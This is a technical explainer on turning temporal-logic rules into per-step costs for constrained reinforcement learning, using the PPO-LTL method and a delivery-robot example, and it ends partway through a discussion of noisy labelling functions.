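# Turning temporal-logic rules into costs for reinforcement learning, and whether the conversion carries over to new environments

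## Reinforcement learning, temporal logic and monitors

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that rates the result, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. A person has to decide how those numbers are assigned. This is awkward for a rule such as "never collide, and after an alarm always return to the dock", because whether the agent is breaking it now depends on what happened earlier. Temporal logic is a formal language for such rules, and software can compile a rule written in it into a small automaton that follows the agent's run and outputs a number, the cost, when the agent breaks the rule. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes its conversion from rules to costs, part of a training method called PPO-LTL, as domain-agnostic and states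 that it "can be applied across diverse environments". That could mean that the procedure, the formula, the cost values, the behaviour that earns reward, or even the trained policy stays the same from one environment to the next. Distinguishing these possibilities requires some terms from reinforcement learning and logic.

### Decision processes, with and without a budget

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). Each *state* in the set $S$ describes the current conditions, such as where the robot is, how full its battery is, and whether it carries a parcel. The *actions* $A$ are what the agent can do. The transition probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the *reward* $r(s,a)$ is the number the agent receives for that step. The process is called "Markov" because the next state depends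 only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

A *policy* $\pi$ assigns to each state a probability for each action. It is what training produces. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

where the *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, scales down rewards that arrive later. With $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now; with $\gamma = 0.99$, about 90%. Where every episode (one run from start to reset) ends at a fixed step, the sum stays finite anyway, and some authors set $\gamma = 1$, as Bacchiani (2026) does in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*.

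A *constrained* Markov decision process adds one or more cost functions $c^{(i)}(s,a)$, each with a limit $d_i$, called the cost budget. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) defines the agent's objective as maximising $J(\pi)$ subject to $J_c^{(i)}(\pi) \le d_i$, where $J_c^{(i)}$ is the same expected sum as $J(\pi)$ with cost in place of reward.

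Suppose a delivery robot can reach its customer through a crowded hall, for a reward of 10 and a 20% chance of a collision, or by a detour, for a reward of 8 and no chance of a collision. If a collision has a cost of 1, the budget for expected cost is 0.1 and there is no discounting, the best policy takes the hall with probability 0.5, for an expected reward of 9 and an expected cost of 0.1. Kushwaha and colleagues cite Eitan Altman's 1999 result that a finite constrained process has an optimal policy that does not change over time but may have to choose between actions at random.

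Subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward does not have the same effect, because no penalty singles out the half-and-half policy. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per collision, the hall is worth $10 - 0.2\lambda$, so the robot always takes the hall if $\lambda$ is below 10, always takes the detour if it is above 10, and has no preference at exactly 10. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns of a cruder failure, in which an agent chooses to collide despite losing 100 points because it expects to gain more elsewhere.

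In the example, a robot that keeps to its budget still hits something on one run in ten. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a bound on expected total cost does not make each action safe. One can instead require $c(s_t,a_t) \le d$ at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues call such hard constraints challenging for learning, and engineers often enforce them with a filter outside the learner.

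### Labels, traces and temporal operators

A state may be a camera image or a list of coordinates, with nothing in it marked "collision" or "dock". Logic works with yes-or-no statements, called *atomic propositions*, so a *labelling function* $L$ takes a state and returns the set of atomic propositions that are true there. In *Reward Machines*, by Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), the function takes a whole step (the old state, the action and the new state), so "collision" can depend on the movement as well as on where it ended. In Bacchiani's set-up, a formula can refer to what happens in the environment only through labels.

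Usually a person writes the labelling function by hand. In *Do It for HER*, Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026) describe a warehouse robot that has to reach a particular object. One piece of code must check whether the robot is within some radius of the object, and another must look up the object's identity and weight in an inventory database. They object that most earlier work treats the labelling function as a black box, which makes errors more likely and makes it harder to generalise from one task to another.

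Apply $L$ to each state of a run and the result is a *trace*, for instance $\{\}, \{\text{alarm}\}, \{\}, \{\text{dock}\}$. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for statements about traces. It has the ordinary connectives $\neg$ (not), $\wedge$ (and), $\vee$ (or) and $\rightarrow$ (if … then), plus operators that look forward in time. On a finite trace whose last step is $H$, they mean the following at step $i$:

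- $X\varphi$ ("next"): there is a step $i+1$, and $\varphi$ holds at it.
- $F\varphi$ ("eventually"): $\varphi$ holds at some step from $i$ to $H$.
- $G\varphi$ ("always"): $\varphi$ holds at every step from $i$ to $H$.
- $\varphi\, U\, \psi$ ("until"): $\psi$ holds at some step $j$ from $i$ to $H$, and $\varphi$ holds at every step from $i$ up to the one before $j$.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0. This version for finite traces is called LTLf. LTL uses infinite traces, and *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023) derives LTL's definitions from those of LTLf by deleting every mention of the trace's length.

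The deletion matters because the same formula can express different rules depending on whether the episode ends. On a finite trace, $X\varphi$ is false at the last step whatever $\varphi$ is, since no next step exists. Over an infinite trace, $G F\,\text{dock}$ requires the robot to return to the dock infinitely often. Over a finite one, it holds exactly when the robot is at the dock at step $H$, because the formula requires a docking at or after every step, including the last. *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* (2024) repeats a general remark by Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi, who introduced LTLf, that directly nesting temporal operators gives uninteresting formulas over finite traces.

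The delivery robot's rule is

$$F\,\text{deliver} \;\wedge\; G\,\neg\text{collision} \;\wedge\; G(\text{alarm} \rightarrow F\,\text{dock}).$$

The robot must deliver its parcel at some point, must never collide, and must visit the dock after any alarm. Bacchiani's running example, on a grid with holes, has the same form. Docking in the same step as the alarm counts, because $F$ includes the present step. The formula sets no deadline for docking and does not require the robot to stay at the dock.

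### Which rules can break, and when

To penalize the robot for breaking a rule, the software has to detect when the violation occurs. This is easy for $G\,\neg\text{collision}$, which the robot violates the moment it collides. For $G(\text{alarm} \rightarrow F\,\text{dock})$ on an infinite trace, there is no such moment, because a robot that has not docked a thousand steps after an alarm might still dock at the next step.

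Alpern and Schneider made this difference precise in *Defining Liveness* (1985). They treat a property $P$ as the set of infinite runs that satisfy it. $P$ is a *safety* property if every run outside $P$ has a finite beginning whose continuations all lie outside $P$. $P$ is a *liveness* property if every finite beginning $\alpha$ has some continuation $\beta$ such that $\alpha\beta$ lies in $P$. A finite part of a run can therefore refute a safety property but never a liveness property, and recent work such as *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) still defines liveness properties as those that no finite part of a run can refute.

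They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The proof takes the smallest safety property that contains $P$ and intersects it with a liveness property that excludes exactly the behaviors in that safety property that are not in $P$. An "until" rule, such as "the robot must not enter a room until someone unlocks it", has both parts. Entering early violates the safety part at a definite time, and the liveness part requires that someone eventually unlocks the room.

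In the delivery formula, $G\,\neg\text{collision}$ is a safety property. $F\,\text{deliver}$ is a liveness property, but a finite run can satisfy it, because nothing that happens after the delivery can make it false. *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (2018) uses the usual term, "good prefix", for a finite beginning that guarantees a formula in this way. The alarm clause is what Alpern and Schneider call a "leads-to" property. No finite run can refute it, and none can confirm it, since another alarm may always come. During a run, software can report only whether a visit to the dock is outstanding.

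Two changes would make it possible to say when the alarm clause has been broken. The first is to add a deadline. "Dock within 20 steps of an alarm" is a safety rule, and it is broken at step 21. The second is to end the episode at step $H$, when every LTLf formula is either true or false. Both require someone to choose a number of steps, and how strict a 20-step limit is depends on the size of the building.

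### The robot's monitor

A *monitor* is an automaton, compiled from the formula, that reads the trace one label at a time and keeps only the information that can still affect whether the formula holds. The delivery formula needs five monitor states. Four of them record whether the robot has delivered the parcel and whether it still has to visit the dock, and the fifth is "broken".

The monitor starts at "not delivered, nothing outstanding". A label that contains "collision" sends it to "broken", and it stays there for good. Otherwise "deliver" switches the delivery answer to yes, permanently. "Dock" clears an outstanding visit, and "alarm" without "dock" in the same label creates one. A short run goes like this:

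| Step | Label | Delivered? | Dock visit outstanding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (empty) | no | no |
| 1 | alarm | no | yes |
| 2 | deliver | yes | yes |
| 3 | dock | yes | no |

The robot satisfies the formula if the episode ends at step 3 but not if it ends at step 2, even though by then the parcel has arrived and nobody has been harmed.

Bacchiani gets the same information by rewriting the formula as the run proceeds. The alarm at step 1 adds "$\wedge\, F\,\text{dock}$" to the original formula, and the docking at step 3 removes it. On this view, a monitor state represents the part of the rule that the rest of the run must still satisfy.

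Researchers use several kinds of machine to turn temporal-logic rules into costs. A *finite automaton* is enough for LTLf, because every formula has a smallest automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying it. Some software reverses this convention. In MASA's *Linear Temporal Logic (LTL)*, a documentation page for a tool that monitors safety rules, the accepting states are the violations, and reaching one produces a cost of 1.

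An infinite trace has no last step to check, so a *Büchi automaton* accepts a trace if the run passes through an accepting state infinitely often. The five-state monitor works unchanged as a Büchi automaton, with "delivered, nothing outstanding" as its accepting state. But for $F G\,\text{dock}$ ("eventually dock and stay there for good"), the automaton has to guess when the robot has docked for the last time, since no finite stretch of trace can show it. A *limit-deterministic Büchi automaton*, the kind that PPO-LTL uses, confines such guesses to an initial part. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes it as behaving deterministically once it has taken an accepting transition. In *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate, 2023), the guess becomes an extra action, and the agent learns when to take it.

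A *reward machine* is a finite-state machine that outputs rewards as it moves between its states. A programmer can write one directly, without a formula. In an example from Toro Icarte and colleagues, an office robot gets a reward of 1 for bringing coffee to the office, but only if it has broken no decorations on the way. Because it has finitely many states, a reward machine cannot express a reward that depends on an unbounded count of visits to some place. Olivieri and colleagues note that the automaton of an LTLf formula is a simple reward machine with only two possible reward values.

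### Why the robot needs the monitor's state

Suppose the robot is at a junction, with the dock to the left and the customer to the right. Turning left may be better if an alarm rang a minute ago, but turning right is better if none did. If the robot's state is only its position, both situations are the same state, so its policy has to treat them alike. The feedback is no longer Markovian, because the same move from the same place has different consequences depending on the past.

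The remedy is to give the policy the *product state* $(s, q)$, which combines the environment's state $s$ with the monitor's state $q$. When the robot takes action $a$, the environment moves to $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ as before, and the monitor moves from $q$ to $q' = \delta(q, L(s'))$, where $\delta$ is its transition rule. The label $L(s')$ comes from the state the robot has arrived in, a detail Bacchiani stresses for stochastic environments, where the state the robot leaves does not determine the next one. Feedback that depended on the history now depends only on the current product state, so ordinary learning algorithms apply again.

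Combining a warehouse of 100 positions with a five-state monitor gives 500 product states. Hasanbeig and colleagues avoid writing out the whole table by keeping only the current monitor state in memory and updating it from each new label. The agent still has to gather experience in more situations, and in the worst case the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Sometimes the environment already records part of what the monitor tracks. If the alarm switches on a lamp that stays lit until the robot docks, and the robot can see the lamp, the monitor's record of an outstanding visit adds no information.

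### Reward, cost and shaping

A monitor outputs a number, and what the agent learns from it depends on how that number enters the objective. Researchers use the terms for this loosely.

*Reward* is what the agent maximises. A *violation cost* is a number that the monitor emits when the agent breaks a rule or leaves an obligation outstanding. This cost is meant to change which policy is best, and it can do so whether the learner keeps it under a budget or subtracts it from the reward. In the crowded-hall example, the robot takes the hall every time if there is no cost.

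*Shaping* in the strict sense is extra reward that helps the agent learn faster without changing the optimal policy. The safe form uses a potential $\Phi$, a score attached to each state, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for a move from $s$ to $s'$. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that this addition preserves the optimal policy. If product states with no dock visit outstanding score 1 and the others 0, then with $\gamma$ near 1 the robot loses about one point when an alarm occurs and regains it when it next docks. A flat bonus of 1 for every docking, by contrast, can make shuttling in and out of the dock all day the optimal policy.

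MASA's code separates the base cost, which is 1 at a violation, from the shaped cost, which adds the potential term. Papers often make this distinction less clearly. For example, Hasanbeig and colleagues write that their algorithm "shapes" a reward function from a formula, but they mean that it builds the reward from scratch, and that reward determines which policy is optimal.

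## How a broken rule becomes a cost

Constrained learners usually take each constraint as an inequality about the agent's state and action, such as a limit on speed. Many rules do not come in that form, and Zhang and colleagues give the British Highway Code as an example. PPO-LTL leaves the constrained learner unchanged and adds a layer of monitors that convert temporal rules into per-step costs it can use.

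### From formula to cost

Before training, software compiles each rule $\varphi_i$ into its own automaton. During training the automata run in step with the environment. After every move the labelling function reports which atomic propositions are true, and each monitor makes one transition. If that transition amounts to a violation, the monitor emits a cost $c_t^{(i)} \ge 0$, whose size depends on a weight that a person chose for the rule in advance. The software adds up the costs of all $K$ rules:

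$$c_t = \sum_{i=1}^{K} c_t^{(i)}.$$

The learner then receives the next state, the reward, the summed cost and a record of the result for each rule. Before PPO-LTL, *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Quint, Xu and colleagues, 2019) had already attached costs to the states of an automaton that reads the agent's run.

A formula with several clauses can have one monitor or several. Zhang and colleagues split "reach the goal and never collide" into the subtasks "always avoid collisions" and "eventually reach the goal". Splitting the delivery robot's formula preserves information, because the five-state monitor for the whole formula moves to "broken" at the first collision and stops tracking whether the robot still has to visit the dock. With a separate monitor for each clause, the alarm monitor keeps working after a collision.

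### How the learner uses the cost

PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used learning algorithm, collects a batch of runs with the current policy and estimates an *advantage* for each action taken, meaning how much better that action turned out than the policy's average in the same situation. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. To keep the policy from changing too much at once, PPO uses *clipping*, which means that its objective stops improving once the new probability of an action differs from the old one by more than a set fraction, say 20%.

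PPO on its own has no notion of a budget. PPO-LTL adds one through the *Lagrangian*,

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big),$$

where $J_R$ is the expected reward, $J_C$ the expected cost, $d$ the cost budget and $\lambda \ge 0$ the *multiplier*. Training alternates between improving the policy for the current $\lambda$ and adjusting $\lambda$. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the multiplier as a learned price of violation, which rises while the agent is over budget and can fall once it is under.

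PPO-LTL has one multiplier $\lambda_k$ and one budget $d_k$ for each rule. It estimates an advantage $\hat{A}_r$ for reward and an advantage $\hat{A}_c^{(k)}$ for each rule's cost, and gives PPO the mixture

$$\hat{A}_{\text{mix}} = \hat{A}_r - \big(\lambda_1 \hat{A}_c^{(1)} + \dots + \lambda_K \hat{A}_c^{(K)}\big).$$

Suppose the robot is at the junction with an unanswered alarm. Turning left towards the dock delays the delivery, so its reward advantage is −0.2, but it also avoids later costs, so its cost advantage is −0.5. With a multiplier of 0.5 the mixed advantage is −0.2 + 0.25 = 0.05, and PPO makes the left turn more likely. With a multiplier of 0.3 it is −0.05, and PPO makes the turn less likely.

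After each PPO update, the algorithm changes every multiplier by

$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\!\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \alpha_\lambda(\hat{J}_C^{(k)} - d_k)\big),$$

where $\hat{J}_C^{(k)}$ is the measured average cost of rule $k$ and $\alpha_\lambda$ is a learning rate. The maximum with 0 prevents the price from becoming negative, which would pay the agent for violations.

### Six steps of the delivery robot

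Let a collision cost 1.0 and each step with an unanswered alarm cost 0.1. The delivery clause has no cost here, because the robot already earns reward for delivering. On a six-step run the monitors produce these numbers:

| Step | Label | Alarm unanswered? | Alarm cost | Collision cost | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (empty) | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | alarm | yes | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | (empty) | yes | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
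| 3 | collision | yes | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 4 | dock | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | deliver | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.3. For simplicity, take a single multiplier of 0.5 for the summed cost, a budget of 1.0 per run and a learning rate of 0.1, and treat this run as the whole batch. The multiplier becomes

$$0.5 + 0.1 \times (1.3 - 1.0) = 0.53.$$

The penalty subtracted from the robot's reward is now 0.53 for a collision, up from 0.50, and 0.053 for a step with an unanswered alarm, up from 0.050. If the average cost in the next batch is 0.6, the multiplier falls to 0.49.

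### Why the price can swing

In the crowded hall, this update can keep the robot from settling on the optimal policy, which is to take each route half the time. A robot that always takes the hall has an expected cost of 0.2, against a budget of 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update adds 0.01 to the multiplier, which takes 1,000 updates to rise from 0 to 10, the penalty at which the detour becomes as good as the hall. Just above 10, a robot that adapts fully switches to the detour. Its cost drops to 0, and each update then subtracts 0.01 until the robot switches back. Averaged over many updates, the cost is close to the budget, but at any given moment the robot's policy is either to always take the hall or to always take the detour.

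Real learners adapt gradually, which reduces the swings, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still lists oscillation as a serious issue for this family of methods. It describes a remedy by Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, borrowed from control engineering, that makes the multiplier also respond to the size of the current excess and how fast it is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates disturbances to the cost and compensates for them. The plain update and the one by Stooke and colleagues can be written as special cases of this method. The experiments so far are in simulation.

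The update also needs tuning. *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 tutorial by Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, describes such methods as simple and flexible but very sensitive to the multiplier's starting value and learning rate, with heavy tuning required in each environment. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 in five environments and set each environment's upper limit at the largest value up to which the agent kept more than 75% of its unpenalized return. The same rule gave a limit of 1 in DarkRoom and 30 in PointGoal and Ant.

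### What the formula leaves open

The six-step calculation depended on several decisions that nobody can read off the delivery formula.

The formula $G\,\neg\text{collision}$ becomes false at the first collision, and nothing that happens later changes that. A monitor can add a cost of 1.0 only when it enters "broken", so a second collision adds nothing. It can also add a cost for every collision, or for every step it spends in "broken". With the per-step option, the collision at step 3 would cost 3.0 by the end of the run.

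Adding a cost only once per run makes the budget easy to interpret. If breaking a rule adds a cost of 1 at most once per run, the expected cost without discounting is exactly the probability of breaking the rule. If the monitor adds a cost at every bad step, an expected cost of 0.3 could mean that 30% of runs have one bad step or that 10% of runs have three. Goodall and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by maximizing reward only over policies that satisfy the rule with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$.

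**Ending or continuing the episode.** In many simulators, a collision ends the run. If it had done so here, the total cost would still have been 1.3, because steps 4 and 5 cost nothing, but the robot would have lost the reward for delivering. Ending a run therefore has two effects that don't appear in the cost function. The robot loses any reward still to come, which acts as an extra penalty, and it avoids any costs still to come, which can lower the total cost for a robot that has left an alarm unanswered for a long time.

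No finite run can violate a liveness rule such as $F\,\text{deliver}$, so the designer has to define a cost for not yet satisfying it. Zhang and colleagues keep the cost of goal-oriented rules elevated until the agent meets the condition, and the 0.1 per step for an unanswered alarm is a cost of this kind. The alternatives are to set a deadline or to check at the end of the run whether the condition is still unmet.

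These methods give different results on the same trace. If the robot docks three steps after the alarm, the per-step penalty totals 0.3. A two-step deadline gives the full penalty for a violation, while a five-step deadline gives none. A check at the end of the run also gives no penalty, because the robot has docked by then. The trace satisfies the original clause, $G(\text{alarm} \rightarrow F\,\text{dock})$, so the per-step method penalizes a robot that has kept the rule. It adds a preference for docking quickly, which the owner may well want but which is not in the formula.

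Converting rules into costs ranks them in a way that the logic does not. In a conjunction, breaking any one clause makes the whole formula false. But if a collision has a cost of 1.0 and each step of unanswered alarm has a cost of 0.1, one collision counts as much as ten steps of unanswered alarm. A robot with a single limit on the summed cost can reach that limit through either kind of violation.

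Separate budgets prevent that exchange. Suppose each rule has a budget of 0.5 and a multiplier that starts at 0.5. After the six-step run, the collision multiplier rises to 0.55 because collisions cost 1.0, and the alarm multiplier falls to 0.48 because the alarm rule cost only 0.3. With the pooled budget, the penalties for both rose together. Separate budgets also make the weights matter less. Doubling both the cost of a collision and the collision budget leaves the set of permitted policies unchanged and affects only how fast the multiplier moves. Zhang and colleagues use separate budgets in their algorithm and a pooled budget with fixed weights in their theory.

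The budget in the example limits cost per run. Zhang and colleagues use a discounted average per step in their theoretical analysis and report average cost per episode in their experiments. Without discounting, a cost of 1.3 per run is about 0.22 per step over six steps and 0.013 over a hundred. Goodall and colleagues point out that discounting also lets an agent lower its measured cost by postponing violations. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision at step 500 counts for less than 1% of a collision at the start.

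### The monitor as a software component

MASA-Safe-RL (MASA), an open-source library for safe reinforcement learning, implements the conversion as a reusable component. Its *Cost Function* page defines a cost function as a mapping from a set of labels to a number. The function takes only labels as input, not positions, images or speeds, so it works in any environment that supplies the right labels.

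In this library a rule that forbids collisions takes two lines of code:

```python
dfa = DFA([0, 1], 0, [1])
dfa.add_edge(0, 1, Atom("collision"))
```

The first line creates an automaton with states 0 and 1, starts it in state 0 and marks state 1 as a violation. The second line moves it from 0 to 1 when the label contains "collision". The automaton stays in its current state if no condition for leaving holds. A wrapper then turns the automaton into a function that reads one label set per step and returns 1.0 or 0.0. The library does not compile temporal formulas, so a person or another program has to build the automaton. In MASA-Safe-RL's *Source code for masa.common.ltl*, the conditions on transitions can contain "and", "or", "not" and "implies", but not "always", "eventually", "next" or "until".

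The code also settles most of the open choices. The cost is 1.0 after every step that leaves the automaton in a violation state. The two-line automaton can't leave state 1, its violation state, so a collision at step 4 of a 30-step run costs 27 in total. At the end of the episode, the wrapper in MASA-Safe-RL's *Linear Temporal Logic (LTL) Safety Constraint* reports this total and whether the run was safe. It also adds the automaton's state to what the agent observes, so the agent learns on product states.

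While the agent is running, MASA's wrapper updates the automaton with the labels of the state the agent has just reached. The library's separate function for tabulating all product transitions uses the labels of the state the agent is leaving, so its automaton runs one step behind the wrapper's. Anyone who trains with the wrapper and analyses the result with the table has to allow for this difference.

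The *LTL Safety Colour Bomb* exercise in MASA-Safe-RL shows how much the feedback depends on the automaton. An agent on a grid moves right four times and enters a cell labelled "bomb". Under a "never bomb" automaton, this is a violation. A second automaton, used with the same grid and labels, allows the agent to enter the cell but requires it to stay one extra step before leaving. The same four moves are then permitted, and the agent breaks the rule only if it leaves at once.

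MASA's temporal-logic monitors handle only safety rules, so an obligation written for them must have a deadline. In a larger version of the grid, an agent that has touched a bomb must reach a "medic" cell in time and remain there. The automaton counts the steps and moves to a violation state if the agent takes too long. Counting requires extra states. For the delivery robot, "dock within 20 steps of an alarm" needs about twenty monitor states, while the version without a deadline needs two. *MASA Safe RL Docs* describes the library as being in very early development.

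A *shield* blocks unsafe actions instead of penalizing them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) computes a shield before training from the safety rule and a coarse model of the environment. The shield intervenes only when an action could lead to a violation. It protects the agent during and after training, provided the model allows for everything the real environment can do. PPO-LTL needs no such model, but it has to learn from violations that have already happened.

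### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Zhang and colleagues prove a theorem about a simplified version of PPO-LTL that has a single multiplier with an upper limit $\Lambda$. PPO-LTL itself has one multiplier per rule and no upper limit. In the simplified version, the policy's parameters $\theta$ stay within a bounded region, the expected reward and cost vary smoothly with $\theta$, and the gradient estimates can have noise and bias up to fixed limits. The bias represents the effects of clipping and of learning from small batches.

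The theorem concerns *stationary points*, where an exact update would change neither the policy nor the multiplier. To measure the distance from such a point, Zhang and colleagues take the change that an exact update would make to the policy's parameters and divide it by the learning rate $\alpha$. They call the result $\mathcal{G}$. A second quantity, $\mathcal{H}$, does the same for the multiplier and its learning rate $\beta$. Write $\overline{\mathcal{G}}_T$ for the expected size of $\mathcal{G}$, averaged over the first $T$ updates. The bound for the policy is

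$$\overline{\mathcal{G}}_T \;\le\; \frac{D}{\sqrt{T}} \;+\; O\Big(\sqrt{\alpha + a^2 + \sigma_\theta^2}\Big) \;+\; O\Big(\big(a^2 + \sigma_\theta^2 + G_{\max}^2\big)^{1/4}\Big), \qquad D = \sqrt{2(\Delta_{\mathcal{L}} + 2\Lambda U_{\max})/\alpha}.$$

Here $\Delta_{\mathcal{L}}$ is the difference between the largest and smallest values of the Lagrangian, and $U_{\max}$ is the largest gap between expected cost and budget. $\sigma_\theta$ and $a$ bound the noise and bias of the gradient estimates, and $G_{\max}$ is the largest gradient in the permitted region.

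The first term shrinks as training gets longer, halving when $T$ quadruples, but the other two do not depend on $T$. Better gradient estimates and a smaller learning rate would reduce the middle term. The last term would remain even with perfect estimates, because $G_{\max}$ depends on the problem rather than on training. The theorem therefore shows that the policy is, on average over training, within some fixed distance of a stationary point. It does not show that this distance is small or that the final policy is within it.

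The bound on $\mathcal{H}$ is even weaker and gives almost no information about the multiplier. By definition, $\mathcal{H}$ is at most $U_{\max}$. Adding up the inequalities in the proof gives a permanent term of about $0.87\,U_{\max}$, plus others, one of which grows as $\beta$ gets smaller.

The theorem does not support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that, in practice, PPO-LTL "can stably minimize constraint violations", because even an exact stationary point can be over budget. Suppose the multiplier in the crowded-hall example has reached its maximum of 5. The hall is then worth 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 9 and the detour 8, so the robot always takes the hall. Its expected cost is 0.2, twice the budget, but the multiplier cannot rise any further. An exact update would change neither the policy nor the multiplier, so $\mathcal{G}$ and $\mathcal{H}$ are both zero, and the robot continues to collide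 in one run out of five. The evidence that PPO-LTL reduces violations has to come from experiments, such as the driving simulation in which it had a lower average collision rate than plain PPO.

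## What can stay the same when the environment changes

Zhang and colleagues call PPO-LTL's conversion from rules to costs "domain-agnostic" and "plug-and-play", but they do not specify what stays the same from one environment to the next. The possibilities, in order from the weakest claim to the strongest, are:

1. The procedure that turns a formula into costs.
2. The formula.
3. The cost values, meaning the price of each violation and the budget.
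4. The behaviour that the costs reward.
5. The trained policy.

If the delivery robot moves from a warehouse to a hospital, the procedure works without change, because the compiler does not depend on the building and the five-state monitor takes only labels as input.

The formula $G(\text{alarm} \rightarrow F\,\text{dock})$ also remains usable as long as some program at the hospital reports "alarm" and "dock", but it may be the wrong rule there. Sending the robot to its dock made sense if an alarm in the warehouse meant that a forklift needed the aisle. If an alarm in the hospital means fire and the dock is behind a fire door, the robot should probably pull over and stop.

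A programmer can keep the same cost values, 1.0 for a collision and 0.1 for each step with an unanswered alarm. But a collision can do more harm in the hospital, where the robot can knock over a patient, than in the warehouse, where the main risk was dented shelves.

Even if the owner is happy with those costs, they may lead to different behaviour in a new environment. If the hospital's dock is ten times as far away, answering an alarm takes much more time away from deliveries, and the best policy may ignore an alarm that was worth answering in the warehouse.

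The trained policy is the hardest part to transfer to a new environment. If it takes the robot's coordinates as input, it may steer the robot towards where the dock was in the original warehouse.

### Which claim PPO-LTL supports

Zhang and colleagues' argument supports only the claim about the procedure. They call the conversion domain-agnostic after describing how PPO-LTL compiles formulas, runs monitors and adds up costs. None of those operations refers to a particular environment.

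Experiments in ZonesEnv and CARLA support the same claim. In ZonesEnv, a simulated robot moves among coloured zones under rules such as "avoid blue until green". CARLA is a driving simulator, and the rules there covered collisions, leaving the track and crossing lane markings. The procedure added about 4% to plain PPO's training time in ZonesEnv and 1% in CARLA.

Almost everything else differed between the two environments. The rules covered different things, the cost limits differed, and Zhang and colleagues trained separate policies. Avoiding collisions was one of the temporal-logic rules in CARLA, while in ZonesEnv hitting a wall brought a penalty separate from the temporal-logic costs. The experiments therefore provide no evidence on whether a formula, a set of costs or a policy carries over.

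*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) makes a similar claim more precisely. It describes its framework as "algorithm-agnostic" and as one that "only relies on a state labelling function", but the method also needs a weight for each formula.

To use PPO-LTL at the hospital, someone has to supply:

- a labelling function that works out "collision", "alarm", "dock" and "deliver" from what the robot can measure there;
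- a weight for each rule;
- a cost budget;
- a discount factor;
- a horizon, meaning the number of steps after which a run ends;
- a time step, meaning how many seconds one step lasts.

All of these except the labelling function are numbers, which a programmer can copy from the warehouse even when they no longer suit the task. The labelling function takes the environment's state as input. If the hospital robot has different sensors, the old function may not run, or it may run but produce labels that no longer mean the same thing.

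### How labels give a formula its meaning

Connecting a symbol such as "collision" to situations in an environment is called *grounding*. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025), a paper on learning this connection from data, defines a task as a combination of an environment, a reward machine and a labelling function. Changing only the labelling function therefore gives a different task.

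The same is true of a formula. With labelling function $L$, the runs that a formula $\varphi$ permits are

$$\{\, s_0 s_1 \dots s_H \;:\; L(s_0)\,L(s_1)\dots L(s_H) \text{ satisfies } \varphi \,\}.$$

Two environments can share $\varphi$ and still differ in what it forbids. Suppose one simulator reports "collision" when the robot's range sensor reads less than 5 cm, and another when its physics engine detects contact between the robot and an obstacle. The formula $G\,\neg\text{collision}$ then gives different verdicts on the same events:

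| Event | Sensor threshold | Physics contact |
|---|---|---|
| Robot drives head-on into a shelf | collision | collision |
| Robot passes a shelf with 3 cm to spare | collision | no collision |
| Robot hits a pallet too low for the sensor to detect | no collision | collision |

A robot trained with the sensor threshold learns to keep its distance from shelves but gets no feedback about low pallets. A robot trained with physics contact can learn to pass very close to obstacles. Both robots may satisfy the formula in every run.

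Labels can also be too coarse. If the labelling function outputs "collision" both for nudging a laundry trolley and for hitting a patient, no formula built from that proposition can distinguish the two. The hospital would need a new proposition, such as "contact with a person", and a formula that uses it. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) state more generally that the labels must preserve enough of what happened to determine the reward.

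### What a 1% error rate does

So far we have assumed that the labelling function correctly detects whatever its programmer intended. Zhang and colleagues likewise treat atomic propositions as facts about the environment. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* that labelling functions in practical settings are "by necessity, noisy and uncertain". A self-driving car, for instance, has to use partly blocked cameras and laser sensors to judge whether a pedestrian is crossing.

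Suppose the hospital robot's collision detector gives a false alarm on 1% of steps, independently from step to step. A monitor that stays in "broken" after one violation needs only one false alarm to get there. If the robot never collides, the probability that the monitor still reports a violation by step $n$ is

$$1 - 0.99^{\,n}.$$

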